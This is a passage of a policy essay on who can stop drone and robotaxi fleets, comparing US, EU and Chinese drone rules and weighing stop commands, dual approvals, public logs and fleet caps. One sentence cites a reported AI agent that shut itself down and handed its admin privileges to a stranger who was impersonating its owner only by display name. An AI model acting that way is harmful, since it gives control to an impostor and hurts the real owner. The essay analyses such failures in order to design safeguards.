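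The FAA publishes temporary flight restrictions to keep drones away from a place. During the 2026 World Cup it closed the airspace around stadiums and some fan events, and pilots who broke the rules risked fines of up to $100,000, confiscation of the drone or criminal charges, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The FAA can issue a restriction quickly, and a delivery company's dispatching software can then route its drones around the area. But the restriction is a notice to operators and can't physically stop a drone. On 9 January 2025 a hobbyist's drone entered closed airspace over a wildfire in Los Angeles and punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane, which was out of service for several days.

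### Europe's U-space

The European Union has gone further towards managing drones in flight. Its Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, lets member states designate areas called U-space, where drone operators must use a certified service provider. Every provider must offer four services: identifying drones over a network, telling operators about restricted areas, authorising flights, and reporting nearby traffic.

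Suppose a delivery drone is crossing a U-space area next to an airport when an air ambulance needs the same airspace. Air traffic controllers temporarily close part of the area to drones. The service providers check this change against the flights they have authorised, and update or withdraw any authorisation that conflicts with it. The delivery company then has to move or land its drone. Authorities can also follow the drone throughout, because its provider continuously receives its position and must share it with them.

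The controllers change what the drone may do but never send it commands, so the operator has to make it comply. An operator whose back end had failed or been taken over by an intruder might not respond, and the authorities could then see the problem through U-space but not fix it. The system also works only in areas member states have designated, and they were slow to designate any. Elsewhere in the EU, governments can restrict drone flights much as the FAA does, but they have no equivalent live view of drone traffic.

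### China's supervision platform

China regulates drones nationally. The State Council and the Central Military Commission, which directs the armed forces, jointly issued interim regulations on uncrewed aircraft that took effect in January 2024. All but the smallest class of drone must report identification data to a single national supervision platform. The three lightest classes must broadcast this data to nearby receivers. Since May 2026, a mandatory standard has required manufacturers to block new drones from flying until their owners register them.

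Some flights in low, open airspace need no approval. For other flights, the operator must apply by noon the day before and gets an answer by nine that evening. An hour before take-off, the operator must report to air traffic controllers and wait for their confirmation. During the flight, the operator must stay in contact with the controllers and follow their instructions. If a drone breaks the rules or endangers the public, police and aviation authorities can order the flight stopped and use technical countermeasures against the drone.

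The published regulations do not give the platform a channel for steering or landing drones. The lack of one matters for security as well as civil liberties, because an intruder who took over a platform that only receives data could spy on the country's drones but not crash them. However, the authorities may not need direct control of the aircraft, because operators in China have little practical ability to refuse an official instruction.

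| System | Can officials see a drone in flight? | Can they change its permission during the flight? | Can they command it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only near a receiver | Yes, by publishing a restriction | No |
| EU U-space | Yes, in designated areas | Yes, through the service provider | No |
| China | Yes, nationally, except for the smallest drones | Yes, by instructing the operator | Not under the published regulations |

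The American system mostly lets the authorities forbid flights. The European and Chinese systems also let the authorities monitor flights and intervene through the operator. In all three, officials need counter-drone equipment to take command of a drone against its operator's will.

### No-fly limits built into drones

A manufacturer can make some rules harder to break by building them into the aircraft. The drone compares its satellite position with a stored map and will not take off in a forbidden area, or stops at the boundary. DJI did this voluntarily for over a decade, and its limits applied to most of the world's consumer drones.

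In January 2025, DJI replaced most of its flight blocks in the United States with warnings, after making a similar change in much of Europe. It announced the American change four days after the collision over the Los Angeles wildfire, which made the decision look badly timed. Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, warned that the change could most affect pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

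Schulman pointed out that built-in limits most help beginners who don't know there is an airport nearby. They may dismiss a warning, but a block will stop them. DJI's best argument against blocks was that they also stopped people who had permission to fly. Fire crews and inspection companies sometimes had to ask DJI to unlock an area where the FAA had already approved their flight, which gave DJI a veto over the American regulator's decisions.

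Built-in limits do little to stop anyone who can change the software or the map, as DJI's update showed. In a delivery fleet, the operator usually controls both, so the limit restrains the drones and the staff who dispatch them but not the people who approve software releases. It would restrain those people only if somebody else held the key needed to change it. Even then, it would control only where a drone flies, and a drone can do harm within its permitted area.

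### Who may stop a drone that disobeys

American law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime. Jamming a drone's radio signals is also generally illegal. Until recently, only certain federal agencies had explicit authority to do either, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*. City police who saw a dangerous drone over a stadium could look for the pilot or call the FBI.

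The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended counter-drone powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison authorities, who may now detect, seize, disable or destroy drones, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement* (2025) says that officers must first be trained and certified, and that the drone must pose a "credible threat". Officers must also use approved equipment. sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026) reports that the FCC, the communications regulator, waived its usual rules in July 2026 so that police could buy and operate systems on an authorised list.

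Few forces could use the power at first. One FBI centre in Huntsville, Alabama, certifies everyone, and by July 2026 it had trained staff from only 46 agencies (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*). The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so that is roughly one in 400. Crenshaw and Roberti, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, want the government to allow training at more sites. In October, 29 governors from both parties also asked for more training (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*).

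There are good reasons to expand counter-drone efforts slowly. Jamming can disrupt other people's communications, and the mobile industry's trade association has asked the FCC to reconsider four of its counter-drone decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). A disabled drone could also fall on people or property. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reports that five federal departments agreed in November 2026 on a joint process for evaluating counter-drone technology, partly to ensure that it doesn't interfere with aircraft navigation.

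These powers suit one suspicious drone near a stadium better than a misdirected delivery fleet. The equipment protects a limited area, while a fleet may be flying over many suburbs at once. Jamming works partly by cutting the link between a drone and its pilot, but a delivery drone flies itself and may carry on or follow its programmed procedure for a lost connection. Jamming would also cut off the company's staff if they were trying to bring the drone home. In most emergencies, the police would do better to phone the operator and have it ground the fleet. The new powers matter most when the operator has lost control or is itself the problem. Even then, the police could protect only the places where they already had trained officers and equipment.

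### What roads could borrow

Road regulators could copy several of these rules without much difficulty. Congress could require robotaxi companies to hold a federal operating certificate that a regulator can suspend at once, as California can already do with its own permits. The certificate could require companies to run background checks on anyone able to command many vehicles and to report every break-in within days, even if no car crashed. It could also require a fuller review of companies whose fleets exceed a set size.

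Under airline law, the US transportation department can review a large airline's fitness again after a substantial change in its ownership or management. A similar rule for robotaxis would let officials examine how a merger such as the one between Tesla and SpaceX affects control of the fleet.

Civil libertarians could reasonably object to a national certificate, because an agency that can ground a dangerous company can also threaten one that has displeased the government. Splitting the power between states, as America does now, makes such pressure harder but a quick national response less likely. The right to appeal an FAA emergency order partly addresses the objection, since a separate body reviews the order within days.

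Requiring permission for each journey would work badly for robotaxis. U-space can compare flight plans because the drones in it have to file them, but a robotaxi shares the street with thousands of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who don't file plans. Broadcasting each car's identity and position would also threaten privacy, since anyone who recorded the signals could learn where passengers were picked up and dropped off.

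Delivery drones are also much simpler to ground than robotaxis. A drone can usually land or return to its base within minutes, which clears the airspace. A robotaxi may have a passenger aboard and a long drive back to the depot, and if it stops where it is, it may block an ambulance.

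## Who should hold a stop command, and what other limits would help

During the blackout of December 2025, San Francisco had no command of its own to move Waymo's cars. After the jams of 4 July 2026, the mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California's transportation secretary for tighter rules during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026) reported that four days after the jams, the head of NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes an American bill that would require operators to have emergency hotlines and to keep cars out of areas that officials close.

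These officials mostly want cars to get out of the way, which a stop command would not achieve. Supporters of a stop command have a worse case in mind, in which a fleet is following harmful orders and its operator can't or won't intervene. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two AI models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm by AI systems. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. In most cases of physical harm, such as those involving vehicles and robots, there was no technical means of stopping the system. The incidents come from a database that mainly collects reported harm, so it probably misses many stops that worked.

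Opponents reply that a stop command could itself be stolen. Participants at a US transport department meeting warned that police access to self-driving cars could also help terrorists, according to The Truth About Cars' *Should Police Have the Ability to Track and Disable Self-driving Vehicles?* (2018). Intruders have already targeted safety systems elsewhere. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

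A halt can also be dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire on an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and left its engine off, as the railway had instructed. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and the crew had not set enough hand brakes to hold the train without it. The train rolled into the town, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

### Five kinds of stop

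The two sides are often talking about different commands. The crudest is a hard cut of power, which leaves a moving car wherever it rolls to a halt, possibly in a fast lane, and makes many kinds of drone fall. An intruder or a malicious employee could do more damage with this command than with any other stop, and an operator would rarely need it. The main exception is when someone has altered a fleet's driving software to injure people, because a car stranded in a fast lane would then be the lesser harm. Fire crews do need to disconnect the battery of a parked electric car, but the cut-off carmakers provide for this works on one car at a time.

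An order to pull over lets the car choose a safe place to stop. Operators need this command for individual cars, such as one that smells of burning. If sent to a whole fleet, it could leave hundreds of cars looking for kerb space at once. A sensible operator would therefore let one employee stop one car but require a second person's agreement to stop many. The order also depends on the driving software, so it may fail if that software is the problem.

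Passengers need an explanation if a stop takes time. In 2013 a carriage of a London Underground train filled with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

Stopping immediately is not always safer. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) argues that many companies and regulators assume an emergency stop poses no unreasonable risk in a city, and so have paid too little attention to what happens when a remotely driven vehicle loses its connection and stops where it is.

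A ban on new trips is much gentler. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Robotaxis could finish their current rides and drive back to the depot. Since rides are usually short, most of the fleet could be off the streets within about an hour, if the depots have room. Misusing this command would cost the company money and leave people without a ride, but it wouldn't block roads. That makes it the safest fleet-wide command to give a regulator, though it wouldn't immediately stop a car that is driving dangerously.

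A local override would let a police officer stop or move a car while standing next to it. Driverless cars have trouble with officers' hand signals and spoken instructions, according to PERF (2025), an American police research organisation that interviewed officials in four cities. In its first guide for emergency crews, Waymo told them to phone a company hotline (Government Fleet, *How Police Will Interact with Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). A control on the car would work even if nobody answered the phone. If the car had no steering wheel, the control would also have to let the officer move the car aside at walking pace.

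People have debated a police kill switch for years. Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* discussed a scenario from the research organisation RAND in which an officer might want one. An officer could use it to stop a passenger without good reason, and a robber could imitate an officer. Either would have to be at the car, which limits the harm to one vehicle at a time. An override that worked by radio or through a password shared among thousands of police agencies would remove that limit, because a single leak could expose every car.

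Officers would also need to know that the control exists. In February 2026, riders near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes.

### A stop that works without the operator

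All the remote commands above could fail if an intruder controlled the operator's servers or the owner refused to send them. To guard against this, a separate body could send a signed stop command over another network, or each vehicle could need regular permission to operate. Perez describes proposals for AI chips that would keep working only while a manufacturer or regulator renewed their authorisation. The idea of treating silence as a warning dates back to at least 1898, when a London railway rule required drivers who ran over a warning charge on the track to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

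A failure of the permission service could stop every vehicle, much as a lost connection may have stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan. Longer permissions reduce that risk. Suppose each permission lasts eight hours, the car renews it every hour, and an expired permission only prevents new trips. An outage of up to seven hours would then have no effect, while a fleet no longer under its operator's control could keep starting trips for at most eight hours. A half-hour permission would end misuse sooner, but even a short outage would then stop service across the city.

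A stop of this kind works against altered driving software only if it runs on a separate computer that ordinary updates cannot change, which would also make flaws in that computer hard to repair. Whoever issued the permissions would have power over the whole fleet, so the commands would need strong proof of who sent them. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

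### A switch in the state's hands

A government with its own stop command could use it against an intruder, a hostile supplier or a reckless owner, but also against the public. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) warns that driverless vehicles could make it cheap to confine a city's population, because officials would need only the cooperation of a few developers or map companies.

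Lockdowns have been rare in the United States partly because they take so many people to enforce. In April 2013, while police hunted a suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing, Massachusetts asked people in the Boston area to stay indoors. Compliance was voluntary, and most people supported the request. Goodall calculates that Boston normally has about one police officer on duty for every 634 residents, whereas crowd control calls for about one per 100 people. Enforcing a long mandatory lockdown would therefore take roughly six times the usual number of officers. If most cars were driverless and had no steering wheel, a government could keep them off the roads with hardly any officers.

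That future is a long way off, since people still drive nearly all cars themselves. A switch for today's robotaxis would strand some passengers but could not confine a city's residents. But if officials gain the power to stop 1,200 cars, they will probably still have it when there are 100,000. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same problem for a switch that could shut down AI systems generally, and lists securing it against "illegitimate power grabs" as an open question.

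Goodall proposes that any lockdown cover the smallest necessary area, allow exceptions such as medical journeys, and end automatically unless officials renew it. California's emergency orders already limit the area affected, because they clear a marked area instead of halting a whole fleet. A government could ignore Goodall's limits unless the cars enforced them, for example by rejecting an order with no expiry time.

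### Approval, delay and records

A company could require two independent parties to approve any change that affects its whole fleet. Two employees offer little protection from their chief executive, so an outsider, such as a testing firm, should hold one of the two signing keys. The outsider would need people on call at all hours and access to confidential code. It may still approve a harmful change, either because the harm can be hard to recognise or because it depends on the company's fees. A ban on new trips could reasonably need only one approval, since it is urgent and does little harm if sent by mistake.

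Releasing updates slowly, one region at a time, would limit how many cars a bad update reached before anyone noticed. Waymo could begin in a city with a few dozen cars and leave San Francisco until last. With ten regions and three days in each, the last region would get the update 27 days after the first. Safety fixes would be delayed too, so companies would want an exception for emergencies. A dishonest chief executive could abuse that exception by calling a harmful update an emergency fix. The delay also wouldn't help if the harmful code stayed inactive until every region had it.

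A public log would record every fleet-wide command in a form that nobody could alter undetected. Some web browsers already reject a website's security certificate unless it comes with proof that a public log has recorded it. Cars could likewise reject any fleet-wide command that lacked such proof, which would make it hard for an owner or a government to give one in secret. The company would have to withhold the details of security repairs until its cars had installed them, to avoid telling attackers about a weakness. Someone would also have to read the log, and an entry might not reveal what a command is for.

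Escrow means giving a third party a copy of the company's keys, or the power to sign with them, for use in an emergency. It could keep a fleet running if a supplier withdrew or an owner refused to issue a safety fix, provided someone else had the servers and staff to use the keys. But it also gives thieves another place to steal the keys from. In 1993 the American government proposed Clipper, a telephone encryption chip whose keys two government agencies would hold in escrow. A researcher found a way round the escrow system the following year, and the plan failed. Splitting a key among several holders would reduce the risk of theft, but a government could still order them all to hand over their parts.

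### Splitting a fleet into separate networks

Vivek and colleagues suggested dividing connected cars among separate networks so that one intrusion could not reach them all. They estimated that if 20 networks each served 5 per cent of a city's connected cars, hacking any one of them would have less than a 10 per cent chance of splitting Manhattan's streets into disconnected parts. That is less than a quarter of the risk they estimated from hacking a carmaker with twice the share, because the streets become disconnected abruptly once enough cars have stopped.

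The estimate assumes the intruder gets into only one network. Twenty networks that use the same software may share the same flaw, and one stolen administrator password may open them all. The estimate also assumes the cars stop at random places. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) found that in Boston, targeted attacks on a small fraction of the road network's nodes disrupted disproportionately many routes. An intruder who controls a network with 5 per cent of the cars could therefore do more harm than the estimate suggests.

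Robotaxi fleets are far too small to break up a city's street network in this model, so splitting a fleet into separate networks would mainly reduce the number of cars to retrieve after an attack. Suppose a fleet of 1,200 cars runs on one network, with a 2 per cent chance each year that an intruder halts it. Dividing the fleet into 20 networks of 60 cars, each with the same 2 per cent risk, raises the annual chance of at least one attack to 33 per cent. Either way, an average of 24 cars are halted each year, but the split fleet has more small stoppages and a much lower chance of one that overwhelms the city's tow trucks.

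That is usually a good trade, though even 60 cars could delay an ambulance. But the company has to run 20 sets of servers and credentials, and if it does this carelessly, each network might be easier to enter than the original one. Splitting also doesn't limit a chief executive who can give orders to all 20.

### Several companies, and a cap on each

A city could instead license several operators, so that no single owner could withdraw most of the service or misdirect most of the cars. Each company would need its own depots and spare vehicles, which would probably raise fares. The weakness is that seemingly separate operators may rent the same driving software or use the same mobile network. In Copenhagen, for example, the three Chinese companies that make buses for Movia are separate but under the same government.

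A cap on the size of each operator's fleet would guarantee some of this variety. The city could base the cap on how many halted cars it can clear. Fifty tow trucks, for example, might clear 400 cars in four hours. A cap of 400 would force Waymo to withdraw two-thirds of its 1,200 cars around San Francisco. If Waymo's crash figures are right, that could cause more injuries as people returned to cars with human drivers. The city could raise the cap as it added tow trucks or as the company proved that it could clear its own cars. A local cap would not stop one owner from running 400 cars in each of 50 cities.

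### Judges

Requiring a judge's approval would make officials justify an order to someone outside the government department that wants it, but it would take time. Officials could order a stop on their own in a small area for an hour or two, but would need a judge's approval for anything larger or longer. Cars could enforce the rule by accepting a longer order only with a court's digital signature.

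An American dispute over oil drilling shows how weak a court ruling can be. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this was not contempt of court. Requiring a judge's approval also has no effect when a company agrees to an official's informal request.

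### Four cases compared

The table shows how each measure would work against four people or bodies that might misdirect a fleet.

| Measure | Outside attacker | Hostile supplier | Company's own head | Government acting unlawfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command held by the operator | Helps unless the attacker controls it | Helps if it works without the supplier | No help | No help, and officials may demand its use |
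| Stop command held by the state | Helps, but attackers may steal it | Helps | Helps | Makes things worse |
| Two independent approvals | Helps | Helps if the supplier controls only one | Helps if one is outside the company | Helps only if one party can safely refuse |
| Slow release by region | Limits a bad update | Little help if the code stays inactive | Little help | Little help |
| Separate networks | Limits the number of cars | No help if one supplier can reach them all | No help | No help |
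| Public log | Helps people notice | Helps people notice | Deters secret orders | Deters secret orders |
| Escrow of keys | Adds a place to steal them | May keep the service running | May keep the service running | Makes things worse |
| Several suppliers | Limits the number of cars | Helps if they are in different countries | Limits leverage | Little help |
| Cap on one operator | Limits the number of cars | No help if operators share a supplier | Limits leverage locally | Little help |
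| Judicial approval of state orders | No help | No help | No help | Helps if officials obey courts |

Separate networks defend well against outsiders but not against the company's own head or a government, because neither has to break in. The second approval is also weak against a government, which can threaten a keyholder who lives under its laws. A keyholder abroad may have to obey a foreign government instead, which brings back the problem of the hostile supplier.

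Leaders can also abolish the rules that restrain them. Forethought recommends that AI companies build security that holds even against their senior executives, and that governments prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to seize power. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, but notes that some are harder to remove than others. A chief executive can cancel a company policy with an email, but removing a key that an outsider holds and every car checks would require the outsider's agreement or new hardware.

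The state's switch helps in three of the four cases and makes the fourth worse, so its value depends on the government and on what the switch can do. In a country where officials obey the courts, a regulator could reasonably have the power to ban new trips, with the ban expiring unless a judge extends it. Emergency crews could close small areas for short periods, and officers could have a control that works only when they are at the car. The operator could still order vehicles to pull over, but would need a second approval from outside the company to stop more than a few. Nobody would be able to cut a vehicle's power abruptly from a distance.

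This arrangement still would not stop a fleet whose software had been altered to ignore every command. Only a separate computer in each car could do that remotely, and access to those computers would be the most valuable thing for an intruder to steal or an unlawful government to seize. A company should not install them until outsiders have tested whether they can resist both threats. Without them, the police would have to block the cars one by one or wait up to a day or two for their batteries to run down.
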